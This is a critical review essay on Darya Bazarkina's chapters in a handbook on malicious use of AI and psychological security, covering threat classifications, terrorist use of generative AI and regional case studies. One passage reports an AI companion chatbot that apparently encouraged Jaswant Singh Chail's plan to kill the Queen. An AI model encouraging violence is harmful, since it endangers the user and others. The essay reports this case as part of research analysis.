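# Darya Bazarkina's chapters in the Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security

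## The handbook and what it means by psychological security

*The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* has 25 chapters on how people can use artificial intelligence (AI) to manipulate what others think and feel, and so disrupt politics, business and relations between states. Palgrave Macmillan published the book in June 2023. It is about 700 pages long and has contributors from 11 countries. Its editor, Evgeny Pashentsev, is a historian at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry and coordinates Research MUAI, an international group of scholars that has studied the subject since 2019. The chapters are behind a paywall, but Pashentsev and Darya Bazarkina, his most frequent co-author in the volume, have also explained their main concepts in freely available articles and reports.

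Bazarkina is a Russian political scientist who came to AI from the study of terrorism. She is a leading researcher at the Institute of Europe of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow and, since 2017, a professor at Russia's Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration. According to her Institute of Europe staff page, she began teaching in 2006 and worked for years in departments of journalism and public relations. Her 2010 monograph examined how the Red Army Faction, a West German far-left group, communicated, and another in 2013 covered communication in terrorism and counter-terrorism in the European Union. New technology began to appear in her titles around 2019, and in 2020 she edited a volume on terrorism and advanced technologies with Pashentsev and Greg Simons. In *Communication Provision of Antiterrorist Activities of the European Union* (2024), she assessed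 the role of communication in EU counter-terrorism since 2001, and in *Right-Wing Terrorism in the European Union* (2025), she named generative AI in terrorist propaganda as a pressing challenge for the near future.

She wrote one chapter of the handbook alone and four with others:

- Chapter 10, on current and future uses of AI by terrorists (alone)
- Chapter 12, on the BRICS countries, at that time Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (with Pashentsev)
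- Chapter 13, on China (with Ekaterina Mikhalevich, Pashentsev and Darya Matyashova)
- Chapter 16, on Japan (with Yury Kolotaev, Pashentsev and Matyashova)
- Chapter 20, on Latin America (with Pashentsev)

### Structure and main claims

After an introduction, Part I covers the forms and methods of malicious use. Pashentsev wrote three of its five chapters, on the classification of threats, deepfakes and agenda setting. The other two cover automated extremism and hate speech. Part II covers malicious use in the COVID-19 pandemic, political campaigns, psychological warfare (organised efforts to weaken an opponent by influencing what people think and feel), terrorism and corporate reputation. Part III, the longest, has ten chapters on countries and regions, including the four that Bazarkina co-wrote. Part IV is about the future, with chapters on the metaverse, AI of human level or above, and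 the kinds of society that a breakthrough in AI might bring.

Palgrave's description of the book highlights four techniques for influencing people's minds and, through them, political and economic life. The first is the deepfake, synthetic video, audio or imagery that makes a person appear to say or do something they did not. Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019) identified two dangers in *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security*. People may believe a fake, such as a forged video of Israel's prime minister discussing plans to take over the Al-Aqsa Mosque, which could spread very fast. Or fakes may become so common that people stop believing genuine recordings. A possible example of the second danger occurred in Gabon in January 2019, when people mistook a real video of President Ali Bongo for a deepfake and a failed coup followed. Pashentsev attributes the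 coup to this mistake, but that is probably too simple, since Bongo had been ill and abroad for months.

Agenda setting means influencing which issues the public thinks about, rather than what it thinks of them. It works through repetition, because the more often people see something, the more important they take it to be, and bots make repetition easy. To show the scale of bot activity, Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite an estimate that bots produced over half of all online traffic in 2016. The estimate is weaker evidence than it appears, because automated traffic includes search-engine crawlers and much else that has nothing to do with persuasion.

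The other two techniques concern emotion. Sentiment analysis software infers what people feel about a topic from emotionally loaded words in blogs, forums or polls, which lets an attacker choose targets or tailor a message to them. Affective computing software detects an emotion and then reacts or simulates one itself. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab in Britain, who answered a survey for Pashentsev's *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), consider such systems a threat partly because they work badly. They doubt the accuracy claims and say companies try to repair the method by collecting still more data about people's lives, which is a worry about surveillance more than about a precise psychological weapon.

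The title of the editor's introduction, "Growing Threats, Delayed Responses", states his thesis. Writing about a second survey of experts, in December 2022, Pashentsev complained that "legislative responses are lagging behind" and pointed to the EU's AI Act, which had not yet passed its first reading in the European Parliament. The EU has since adopted the Act, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the example has held up fairly well. *Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (Vacarelu, 2023), another chapter in the handbook, calls for a new national and international legal framework to prevent and punish such uses.

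The other half of the thesis, besides the slowness of laws, is that the threat keeps growing. The evidence for this is mostly Pashentsev's judgement. In 2021 he listed eight advantages that AI gives to psychological operations and considered two already achieved, the volume of information and the speed of its spread. He called the assessment "qualitative and rather approximate". In the Russian International Affairs Council's 2024 article *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, he listed nine and counted six as achieved, including predictive analytics and new ways of obtaining data. He did not yet count credibility and emotional force as achieved. He gives no measure for any of the advantages, and his judgement on those two seems at odds with a test he cites elsewhere, in which researchers had WormGPT, a chatbot built for criminals, write a fraudulent email and found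 the result "remarkably persuasive".

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues from which Bazarkina and Pashentsev took several examples, left open whether attackers or defenders would end up with the advantage. Bazarkina and Pashentsev wrote in 2019 that a means of attack can become an equally effective means of defence if people adapt it fast enough. Pashentsev also holds that malicious use does far more damage in a "sick society", one with deep inequality and failing institutions. In *Under the editorship of the Chief Researcher*, its 2023 announcement of the book, the Diplomatic Academy of the MFA of Russia also traces the threats "above all" to a crisis of modern civilisation. That claim is much broader than one about deepfakes and much harder to test.

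### Malicious use and psychological security

In the handbook, malicious use of AI (MUAI) means the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. This excludes accidents and AI systems that act against their users' wishes. Pashentsev defined it in 2021 as "an intentional antisocial action, whether in explicit or implicit form", and kept the wording almost unchanged in 2024. He lists individual criminals, corrupt officials, financial and commercial firms, media, terrorists and neo-fascists as possible culprits.

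The definition depends heavily on the word "antisocial", which he does not define. The word can include legal acts. In 2020 he and Bazarkina suggested that Google may have engaged in malicious use when it lowered the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in its search results, although they described the company as acting openly and legally. Someone who regards those outlets as propaganda would call the same decision a defence. An analyst therefore has to decide whose interests count as society's before applying the definition.

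In the 1940s, the American psychologist Abraham Maslow used the idea of psychological security for a personal need, the desire for stability and confidence about the future that people have once they have food and shelter. Bazarkina and Pashentsev begin with Maslow but take their working definitions from Russian authors. The first defines psychological security at the national level as the protection of citizens, groups and the whole population from negative psychological influences. The second, quoted from G. V. Grachev (1998), adds that these influences cause "dysfunctional social processes". Maslow's security is something a person feels, while the Russian definitions describe protection from outside influence, so people under successful covert manipulation may feel secure even though they lack that protection.

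In 2019 the pair found no definition of psychological security for the international system, and proposed defining it as the protection of international relations from "negative information and psychological influences" that arise from various factors of international development. These factors include deliberate efforts by states, non-state groups or supranational bodies to destabilise the international situation for competitive advantage. The destabilisation may be partial or complete, local or global, brief or lasting, hidden or open. The definition excludes very little. Economic sanctions count, for instance, because those who impose them also intend to weaken a population's readiness to resist.

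This breadth separates psychological security from cybersecurity and disinformation. Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data, so a specialist would treat a phishing attack as a theft of passwords, while Bazarkina and Pashentsev study its effect on people's minds. In 2020 they described psychological security as the part of information security concerned with that effect. Disinformation is false content that somebody spreads on purpose, but a genuine leaked document or a real explosion can also have a negative psychological influence. In its 2016 Information Security Doctrine, which Bazarkina and Pashentsev quote, the Russian government lists influence that undermines "patriotic traditions" among the dangers. Because the concept is so broad, true and well-founded criticism can be treated as an attack.

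### Sorting the threats

Bazarkina and Pashentsev offered a first classification of malicious use in 2019, on five scales.

| Scale | Values |
|---|---|
| Ease of implementation | already in practice; possible but not yet used; future; unidentified |
| Territory | local, regional, global |
| Damage | insignificant, significant, major, catastrophic |
| Speed of spread | slow, fast, rapid |
| Form of spread | open, hidden |

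The first scale is the most informative. Deepfake pornography of celebrities was already in practice in 2019. IBM researchers built DeepLocker to show how malware could hide its purpose until it reached one particular victim. It fits the second value because the capability existed only as a demonstration. At the speculative end, the authors describe "synthetic information products" that would drive large numbers of people into depression and then steer their behaviour by suggestion. They borrow the idea from two Russian writers and give no evidence that anyone could build them.

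The remaining scales lack thresholds, so an analyst cannot tell where "fast" ends and "rapid" begins. In 2020 the authors gave two reference points for damage, classing a drop in one company's profits as insignificant and the start of a full-scale war as catastrophic, and left a fuller classification to future research. The scheme is useful as a checklist of questions about an incident, but it cannot rank two incidents unless they differ enormously.

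Their 2020 scheme has had a longer life. It sorts threats into three levels, according to the part that psychological damage plays in them.

At the first level, someone spreads a false negative image of AI. For example, a group might invent a story that a hospital's diagnostic software has been killing patients, which could slow the adoption of a useful technology or set off protests. At the second level, people do use AI maliciously, but attacking public consciousness is not their main goal. Criminals might have a language model write emails in a bank's name so they can empty accounts. This may frighten the victims, but the criminals are after money. At the third level, people use AI maliciously chiefly to do psychological damage. They might try to start a panic by releasing a deepfake of a central banker announcing that all deposits are frozen.

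Oddly, the first level involves no malicious use of AI. A person can make up a false story about hospital software without using AI at all. Pashentsev acknowledges this in his introduction to *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024), a report from the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, the Moscow centre he directs. He writes that AI itself is "not directly involved" at that level. The scheme is a list of ways AI can figure in psychological harm, as a subject of lies or as a tool.

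Bazarkina and Pashentsev call the third level the highest because it could one day allow aggressive actors to control public consciousness. They do not mean that its harms are always the worst, and Pashentsev accepts that threats at the lower levels may be catastrophic. In 2024 he went further and argued that reliable psychological control over an enemy would make the other two levels merely auxiliary. His examples fall well short of that kind of control. He writes that an AI avatar of Yoon Suk-yeol helped Yoon win South Korea's presidential election in 2022, but the figure he gives is seven million visitors to the avatar's website, which measures curiosity rather than how many votes changed.

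The 2024 report, for which Pashentsev refers readers to pages 23–46 of the handbook, keeps the three levels but makes two changes. The first level now covers inflated expectations of AI as well as fears. Malicious actors can feed the hype, which may end in a collapse of technology shares, bad decisions and social conflict. This addition is sensible, since a false image of AI can also be too favourable. Pashentsev also now calls deepfake fraud "borderline" between the second and third levels when criminals use the deepfake for a short-term effect on specific people.

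### Two hard cases

The authors describe false negative images of AI but give no test for telling them from warranted warnings. In the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report, Pashentsev writes of "deliberately distorted" interpretations that serve antisocial groups, and of a negative reaction that is excessive and artificially created. These phrases contain three conditions: the claim is false, the speaker knows it, and somebody gains. Together they would make a reasonable standard, but he does not explain how to establish any of them.

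Employment shows the difficulty. Pashentsev's example of a first-level threat is "horror stories" that robots and AI will soon force everyone out of work. A few pages later he lists mass unemployment among the first real risks of AI, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, and concludes that unemployment will worsen sharply over time. The horror story differs from his own forecast only in the words "soon" and "everyone". That difference is real but one of degree, and a trade union or a newspaper could cross the line by exaggerating slightly. In his article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he writes that actual mistakes in introducing AI, as well as malicious actors, may fuel lasting panic about it. The scheme has no level for a true grievance that somebody exploits.

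In practice, Bazarkina and Pashentsev have sometimes judged a warning about AI without examining whether it was accurate. In 2020 they treated a speech by George Soros as a first-level threat because he had warned at Davos the year before that AI could help consolidate totalitarian control in China. A survey that Pashentsev himself cites also gives some reason to doubt that fear of AI comes from ignorance. In August 2023 the Pew Research Center found that among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, 47% were more concerned than excited and 15% were more excited than concerned, although people who have heard a lot about AI don't necessarily know a lot about it. A usable criterion would have to start with the evidence for the particular claim at the time someone made it, and only then consider motives.

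The second case, a fraud that also spreads fear, has two criteria. In 2020 the authors considered the theft of a large sum from a bank with the help of AI. The theft is a second-level attack even if customers panic, because the panic is a side effect. If the thieves also run a broad information campaign, the threat rises to the third level. This first criterion depends on what the attackers do to spread fear, which an investigator can observe. The 2024 treatment of deepfakes uses the audience as the criterion instead. Deceiving one accountant is a borderline case, whereas a deepfake that shapes the reactions of a mass audience in the attacker's interest belongs to the third level.

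The two criteria usually agree, but not always. For example, a deepfake advertisement might show a celebrity recommending a worthless investment to millions of viewers. Its makers want money and don't intend to frighten anyone, so the main-aim rule of 2020 places it at the second level, but the audience rule of 2024 places it at the third. The authors do not say which rule should take precedence.

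Both rules also depend on facts that are often missing. In May 2023 several verified Twitter accounts shared a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, and the US stock market dipped briefly. If a trader made the image to profit from the fall, it was a fraud that used fear, but if a hostile government made it to cause alarm, it was a clear third-level attack. Pashentsev lists the episode under the third level without identifying the maker or the motive.

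## Terrorist use of AI as a psychological threat

Bazarkina's solo chapter in *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security*, chapter 10, concerns the psychological side of terrorists' use of AI, both now and in the future. It occupies pages 251–272, behind the paywall. Her open publications of 2019 and 2020 contain an argument on the same subject, which she may have changed or extended in the chapter. In outline, the earlier argument runs:

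1. Terrorism works through fear and publicity.
2. Terrorist groups take up new technology once it is cheap and easy to obtain.
3. AI is becoming cheaper and more widespread.
4. So AI will strengthen terrorists' propaganda, recruitment and intimidation.

The 2019 article by Bazarkina and Pashentsev is based on the first premise and deals more with the psychological effect of attacks than with the physical damage. They write that people react to a crisis much as they always have. Subordinates lose confidence in their leaders, and leaders have to make major decisions quickly and under stress. They think AI could make such crises faster and bigger.

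In her conference paper *The Threat of Using Advanced Technologies by Terrorists* (2020), Bazarkina supported the second premise with terrorists' documented use of drones, encryption software and tools for monitoring social media. She inferred that terrorists will be able to use other new technologies once ordinary consumers can. She argued from the third premise to the conclusion in a remark quoted in Tasnim News Agency's *AI Technology May Threaten Int’l Psychological Security*, saying that cheaper AI "might elevate the threat of terrorist acts to a fundamentally new level".

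Bazarkina's premises don't quite support her conclusion. A group may be able to use a technology but choose not to, or may use it without frightening anyone who wasn't already afraid. The claim of a "fundamentally new level" needs even more support.

### The image of advanced technology

Part of Bazarkina's argument applies even to terrorists without advanced capabilities. *The Threat of Using Advanced Technologies by Terrorists* discussed *Kybernetiq*, a German-language magazine that jihadists launched to recruit young people. The magazine published technical advice and a science fiction story with an approved ideological message. Bazarkina argued that such material promotes an image of the terrorist as part fanatic and part skilled hacker. This image may appeal to young technology enthusiasts, IT professionals and people who follow both politics and AI. In 2019 Bazarkina and Pashentsev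 had suggested that recruiters might enter communities of programmers and science fiction fans, whose outlook may be more critical than that of young religious radicals, and even materialistic.

A group can therefore gain from looking advanced before it is, and any skilled people who join may supply the missing capability. I find no comparable idea in the sceptical literature.

 

Later evidence suggests that a high-tech image can also backfire. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes how the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan promoted AI in the June 2025 issue of its magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, and called using it a personal religious duty. The publisher soon retracted that claim, and some researchers attribute the retraction to ridicule from other jihadist groups. The magazine's advice on AI was shallow, and included using a chatbot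 to think up halal business ideas. Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that a movement that wants to seem authentic or sacred risks its legitimacy if a machine writes its theology. *Kybernetiq* shows that propagandists wanted a high-tech image, but researchers would need evidence from recruits to find out whether that image attracted them.

### Two scenarios from 2019

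Bazarkina and Pashentsev also imagined two attacks. In the first, terrorists use sentiment analysis to choose victims and chatbots to deceive them, and carry out killings in several countries at once. They then claim responsibility in order to discredit the victims' governments, or issue the claims in the name of allied governments to turn leaders against one another.

In the second, terrorists obtain a forecasting system like EMBERS. This US intelligence research programme began in 2012 and processed about five million messages a day to predict events such as civil unrest. The terrorists time mass killings to coincide with predicted protests, then use bots and deepfakes to blame the government, a religious body or a foreign state.

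The early steps of the second scenario are weak. A group hardly needs EMBERS to know that a country is in turmoil, and the article does not explain how terrorists would get hold of such a system. The last steps are much more realistic. Almost anyone can now fabricate a claim of responsibility, and it can work even if officials correct it within a few hours.

These scenarios were combined with case analysis, the close study of particular incidents. A case can show that somebody did something at least once, and sometimes how, but not how common the practice is or what difference it made. Scenario analysis can show that a sequence of events is coherent and where a defender might interrupt it, but it doesn't provide a probability. Long scenarios also tend to seem likelier than they are. If a plot has five steps, and each has an even chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the plot has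 about a 3% chance of success.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev write that their study confirms their main hypothesis, that malicious use of AI raises threats to "a qualitatively new level", but two imagined attacks can only illustrate that hypothesis.

### What terrorists have done with generative AI

Documented terrorist use of AI grew quickly after 2022, when chatbots and image generators reached the public. James Stevenson, writing for CREST, a British security research centre, reports that a user of an Islamic State chat server posted about ChatGPT on 6 December 2022, within a week of its release. The user said he had asked it how to establish a caliphate and found it "smarter than most activists".

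Most of the later cases involve propaganda. After the Islamic State attacked Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about the attack. According to Broekaert and Clarke, other supporters then argued about whether they could use tools trained on disbelievers' data. In later videos they blurred the synthetic newsreader's face, apparently to respect a ban on creating likenesses of living beings. Similar bulletins followed attacks in Afghanistan that May. The group's official media also appear to have used AI for images and translation.

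Far-right users have acted just as quickly. Less than three hours after the murders in Southport, England, in July 2024, an account on X posted an AI-generated image of knife-wielding men in traditional Muslim dress beside a crying child. According to CREST, the post received around 900,000 views. The case is relevant to psychological security, but the account wasn't known to belong to a terrorist group, and the view count doesn't measure how many people became more afraid or more hostile.

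Evidence that terrorists use AI for planning is weaker. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian cite Indian investigators who reportedly allege that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi sought technical advice from YouTube and ChatGPT. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that ChatGPT's help was decisive, since he also used YouTube.

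Researchers' judgements have changed little as cases have accumulated. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, called terrorist experiments with generative AI relatively limited. Blasiak (October 2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, saw growing evidence of use but considered most of it exploratory. Baele describes extremist uses as "sporadic and disjointed". All three may be underestimating how much terrorists and their supporters use AI, because supporters who translate propaganda with a chatbot often don't mention it.

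### How the premises hold up

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. CSIS calls fear "the whole point of terrorism", and the sceptics start from much the same view.

The second premise is about half right. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), by the United Nations bodies UNICRI and UNCCT, describes terrorists as early adopters of emerging technologies, but its summary also acknowledges their traditional preference for firearms, blades and vehicles. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University reconcile the two observations in *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's counter-terrorism centre. Terrorists were early to use newspapers, television and social media because terrorism is a form of communication, but for attacks they usually choose whatever is cheap and at hand. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over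 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

Earlier predictions that ignored this difference have so far not come true. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks as a "weapon of mass disruption". By May 2026, the CTC Sentinel article notes, analysts still could not confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. AI could change that, but according to the article, cyberattacks by hostile states and criminal networks are potentially far likelier and more damaging than AI-enabled terrorism.

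Bazarkina was right about the third premise. Chatbots are free or cheap, and CSIS reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026. But access remains uneven. In Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, only 13% of people used the internet in 2025.

Glazzard and his co-authors disagree mainly with the conclusion. They accept that generative AI makes propaganda and research more efficient, but find limited evidence that it changes the nature of terrorism or greatly improves operational capability. Their main argument is that people filter what they see through existing beliefs and social ties, and that most propaganda fails to persuade however polished it is. Easily produced propaganda also has to compete for limited attention with everyone else's easily produced content.

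They are equally sceptical about chatbots that radicalise people. Mantello, Ho and Podoletz predicted in another chapter of the handbook that chatbots "will play a dominant role in online radicalization". The usual example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 after he had discussed killing the Queen with an AI companion. The chatbot seems to have encouraged him, but no terrorist group had built it or directed it at him. In a 2022 experiment that Baele recounts, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher used a language model to add tens of thousands of posts to an extremist message board, and users took a long time to work out what was happening. The experiment showed that a machine can pass as a fellow extremist, but not whether its posts changed anyone's mind.

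Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to reinforce existing trends, such as decentralisation and attacks by lone individuals, and to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. Their agreement with the Coventry authors is not fully independent evidence, since their CSIS paper quotes the Coventry authors' CTC Sentinel article on how speculative many warnings are. Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view from their own monitoring of Islamic State networks. They think AI makes the worst cases more severe but the more likely harms only moderately worse, and add that small gains can compound.

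Baele sorts the debate into two deliberately exaggerated positions. The alarming one is that AI lets extremists produce endless content in any language at little cost, while governments respond too slowly. The reassuring one is that laws, company safeguards and detection software contain the problem, and that many extremists don't want the technology anyway. Bazarkina partly fits both, because she expects a new level of threat but also expects AI to be an effective defence. Baele objects that both positions treat AI as a revolution, when it may be one more technology that extremists and states each absorb. Bazarkina's phrase "fundamentally new level" is open to that objection.

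### What Bazarkina could reply

Her best reply is that the sceptics mostly ask whether AI gives terrorists new capabilities or more recruits, and a psychological threat requires neither. Suppose a man with a knife kills two people, and within an hour a convincing video shows a second attack that never happened. The attacker is no more capable, but parents may keep their children at home and a crowd may go looking for someone to punish. The argument that propaganda rarely converts people is weak here, because frightening a person for an afternoon is far easier than persuading them to join the Islamic State. CSIS itself accepts that terrorists may need only to cause confusion or outrage, even if audiences don't fully believe what they see.

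This reply would be stronger if it compared synthetic material with ordinary rumour. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, internet users wrongly named a student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect, and the accusation spread widely without AI. Researchers would have to show that synthetic material worsens the fear or disorder after an attack more than ordinary rumour does, and the cases so far show only that such material circulates.

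She could also point out that terrorism involves very few people. An advertisement that failed with 99,999 people out of 100,000 would be a failure, but for a terrorist message the one remaining person may be enough for an attack. Such messages can therefore have little effect on average and still seriously increase the danger. But an effect that small would be hard to detect, which makes the claim hard to test.

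Finally, Bazarkina was writing about the future. Generative tools have been widely available for only about four years, and the models available in December 2026 are much more capable than those used in most of the documented cases. This is a good reason to consider the question still open, but it doesn't establish her conclusion. Because her forecast has no date, no amount of contrary evidence could refute it.

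### Preventive measures

Bazarkina and Pashentsev proposed defences against each scenario. For the first, they wanted security services to use AI to check that public events are genuine, and suggested certificates that any invited citizen could verify. They also proposed tracking people's movements in dangerous areas and unusual departures from their routines, provided the monitoring stays passive unless there is a threat. For the second, they recommended that governments use predictive analytics to foresee unrest and prevent it through social and economic policy. They also called for joint projects among religious communities, public explanation of terrorists' political and economic aims, and specialised research centres. They added that governments should stop recruiters without alienating technically minded young people.

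Certificates would protect people from fake events, but whoever issues them could withhold them from opposition rallies. Tracking also poses a political problem, and it can flag many innocent people even when the software is accurate. If 100 people in a population of 10 million were planning attacks, software that correctly classified 99% of planners and 99% of everyone else would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. CSIS warns about such false positives and about officials who trust the software too much. It recommends independent audits and judicial review.

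Baele warns of a longer-term ratchet in which extremists adopt a technology, the state responds with new powers and its own version of the technology, and the extremists adapt in turn. The state becomes more intrusive and the world less secure. Bazarkina and Pashentsev saw part of this risk in 2019, when they rejected the use of better perception management to serve corrupt elites, but they did not propose any institution to prevent it.

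Their plan for counter-propaganda is also hard to reconcile with their first premise, that terrorism works through fear and publicity. They suggested that AI could make anti-terrorist material more attractive and sometimes shocking, for instance by showing the results of atrocities in vivid sound and colour. A government that broadcasts those scenes may spread the fear for the terrorists.

Other defences carry less of that risk. CREST lists labels on AI-generated images, shared databases that help platforms recognise altered extremist material, and games that teach people to spot manipulation. All of these would be useful even if the sceptics are right about terrorism. This matters because money and attention devoted to AI-enabled terrorism are not available for other counter-terrorism work, as the CTC Sentinel article points out.

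## AI manipulation in the BRICS countries, China, Japan and Latin America

The four chapters that Bazarkina wrote with others are about whole societies and give similar explanations of why AI manipulation grows. It does so where people understand little about technology, cybercrime is common, work is scarce or politics unstable, and relations between states are tense. The chapters' abstracts are free to read. An article that Bazarkina and Pashentsev published in 2020 and the 2024 BRICS report of the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting are also free to read, and contain far more detail on most of these countries. Bazarkina and Pashentsev wrote the report's sections on Brazil, India, South Africa and Russia, and worked with two colleagues on the one about China.

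### Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa

Chapter 12, by Pashentsev and Bazarkina, covers the countries then in BRICS, except China. In the abstract, they name deepfake disinformation and election bots as threats. They attribute the growth of malicious use of AI to low technical literacy, cybercrime, unemployment and psychological warfare amid rising international tension. They add that governments are acting against both the operations and the conditions behind them.

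The 2024 report describes a typical election case from Brazil. In August 2022, a fake video showed the television presenter Renata Vasconcellos announcing a poll in which Jair Bolsonaro led Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In the real poll, Lula led 44% to 32%. The video was on YouTube only briefly but also circulated in WhatsApp groups. Lula won the election that October. The authors do not estimate how many people believed the fake.

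Bazarkina and Pashentsev's Indian cases include deepfakes that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) used in its own campaign in February 2020. The party used AI to make its Delhi leader, Manoj Tiwari, appear to speak English and Haryanvi, and sent the videos to about 5,800 WhatsApp groups. Bazarkina and Pashentsev accept that the aim was to cross a language barrier. They also discuss the Twitter bots that pushed hashtags for and against Prime Minister Narendra Modi in 2019, and call their impact "rather modest" because few voters used Twitter.

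Some of the other cases do not fit the concept of malicious use well. In 2023, lawyers in Johannesburg relied on court judgments supplied by ChatGPT that turned out to be irrelevant or wrongly cited. The magistrate found the lawyers "overzealous and careless" but not deceitful. The authors place the episode on the border between the second and third levels of threat, although they define malicious use as intentional.

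Sometimes there is also no evidence that AI was involved. In 2020 the pair described about thirty Russian websites set up to exploit demand for family benefits, and noted that they had no information that the fraudsters were using AI. In the 2024 report they repeat the case without that caveat. They also cite a survey in which 45% of Russians had encountered phishing attacks in 2021, and call the figures "an indication of the attackers' ability to quickly master AI technologies". But the survey predates ChatGPT and shows only that phishing was common.

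A much clearer Russian case came on 5 June 2023, when radio and television stations in several regions broadcast a fake address by President Vladimir Putin announcing martial law in three regions and a mobilisation. Whoever made it was probably trying to cause alarm, which would make it a third-level attack.

### China

Bazarkina wrote chapter 13 with Mikhalevich, Pashentsev and Matyashova. The abstract lists phishing, malicious use in video games, deepfakes and chatbots as threats. It attributes them to disputes over the governance of Hong Kong and Taiwan, terrorism, and growing pressure from the United States, China's main rival in AI. Government responses include action against the monopoly of IT companies, limits on AI products' harmful effects on public consciousness, and looser rules for autonomous systems.

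The 2020 article discusses two chatbots that the Chinese company Tencent withdrew in 2017. When a user praised the Communist Party, one of the bots asked whether such a corrupt and incompetent regime could live forever. Bazarkina and Pashentsev suggest that frustrated social media users could teach a bot such views, and that hostile actors could do so deliberately, though they don't accuse the developers of sabotage. The supposed harm in this case, however, is criticism of a ruling party.

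The 2024 report describes a more ordinary deception, in which a man used ChatGPT to write a false story about a train killing nine road workers. Twenty-one accounts published the story, which had about 15,000 views, and police in Gansu province detained him in May 2023. That month the national internet regulator said it had removed 107,000 fake news accounts and 835,000 pieces of false information. These totals don't show whether the regulator was right to call the material false.

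The Chinese government still presents AI disinformation as a matter of national security. Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reports the ministry's warning that malicious actors could use AI tools to fabricate disinformation and incite ideological confrontation. Since September 2025 China has also required both visible labels and metadata labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A labelling rule is easier to apply fairly than a ban on harmful content, because officials only have to find out how the material was made.

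### Japan

In the abstract of chapter 16, Bazarkina, Kolotaev, Pashentsev and Matyashova write that the United States and China are competing over Japan, an important partner for both. Japanese public opinion will help decide the direction of the country's foreign policy, so they expect that foreign actors and domestic interest groups may try to sway it with AI. They also think Japanese popular culture has spread an image of Japan as a country full of advanced technology. The abstract doesn't describe any incidents or government measures, or identify the "aggressive political actors" whose influence is growing.

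Aoi, Innes and colleagues, writing in a journal linked to NATO, study how Russia and China use deceptive information against the "Free and Open Indo-Pacific", a pillar of Japan's foreign and defence policies. They cover information manipulation in general, so their work isn't direct evidence about AI, but it suggests that a study of who wants to influence Japanese opinion has to include Russia and China as well as the United States. In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed the country's first general law on AI, which mainly promotes the technology and contains no penalties for misuse.

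### Latin America

Chapter 20, by Pashentsev and Bazarkina, covers bot wars, deepfakes that destroy reputations, and social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or information. In the abstract, they blame unstable economies and politics for an increase in both cyberattacks and psychological operations, and say the public is still not aware enough of the danger. They don't describe there what governments have done, but they do draw attention to companies that sell online political campaigning purely for profit. This is one of their more useful observations, because any party or government can hire such a company and the customer may be hard to trace.

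The chapter's references include press reports on political bots in Argentina and disinformation in Honduras. They also include a study of Venezuela by Forelle and colleagues (2015), who found that fewer than 10% of retweets of politicians came from bot-related platforms and that the bots promoted harmless political events more often than they attacked opponents.

The authors also treat US efforts to push China out of the region's high-tech market as a separate category of threat. They cite reports on Chile, which in 2021 cancelled a passport contract with the Chinese company Aisino amid worries about data safety and Chile's visa-free access to the United States. That may be unfair commercial pressure, but it did not require AI. The South African section of the 2024 report has a similar problem, since its main first-level case is a US campaign against the telecoms company Huawei, together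 with a conspiracy theory linking Huawei's 5G equipment to COVID-19.

### A recording from Tamil Nadu

As with the fake Pentagon image, the level of threat in one Indian case depends on facts that are hard to establish. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader in the state of Tamil Nadu, released a 26-second recording in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording "machine-generated". Annamalai then released a clearer clip in which the minister seemed to praise the BJP. Analysts tested both clips for the news site Rest of World. Some found the first very likely fake and others found its quality too poor to judge, but all considered the second authentic.

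If somebody faked the first clip to discredit the minister, it was a third-level attack. If a blackmailer had made it and privately demanded money, it would have been a second-level threat, because any fear it caused would have been a means of getting the money. If a politician blames AI for words he really spoke, that is a first-level threat, because the lie is about AI.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev discuss the whole affair under the third level. They reason more carefully in their section on Brazil, where they discuss João Doria, a São Paulo politician who dismissed a compromising video as a deepfake in 2018, and conclude that deepfakes can be both a first-level and a third-level threat. This is better because a false denial deprives the public of true evidence, which is a different harm from deceiving it with a fake.

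### What the social conditions explain

The authors' shared explanation contains several claims. Low technical literacy could make people easier to deceive. Unemployment could turn more people to fraud, or make workers more receptive to scare stories about robots. Tension between states gives governments a reason to attack one another. Each claim is plausible but needs its own evidence, and the abstracts and open texts mostly list the conditions alongside the incidents. Bazarkina and Pashentsev do not compare countries with high and low unemployment, or follow one country as its technical literacy improves.

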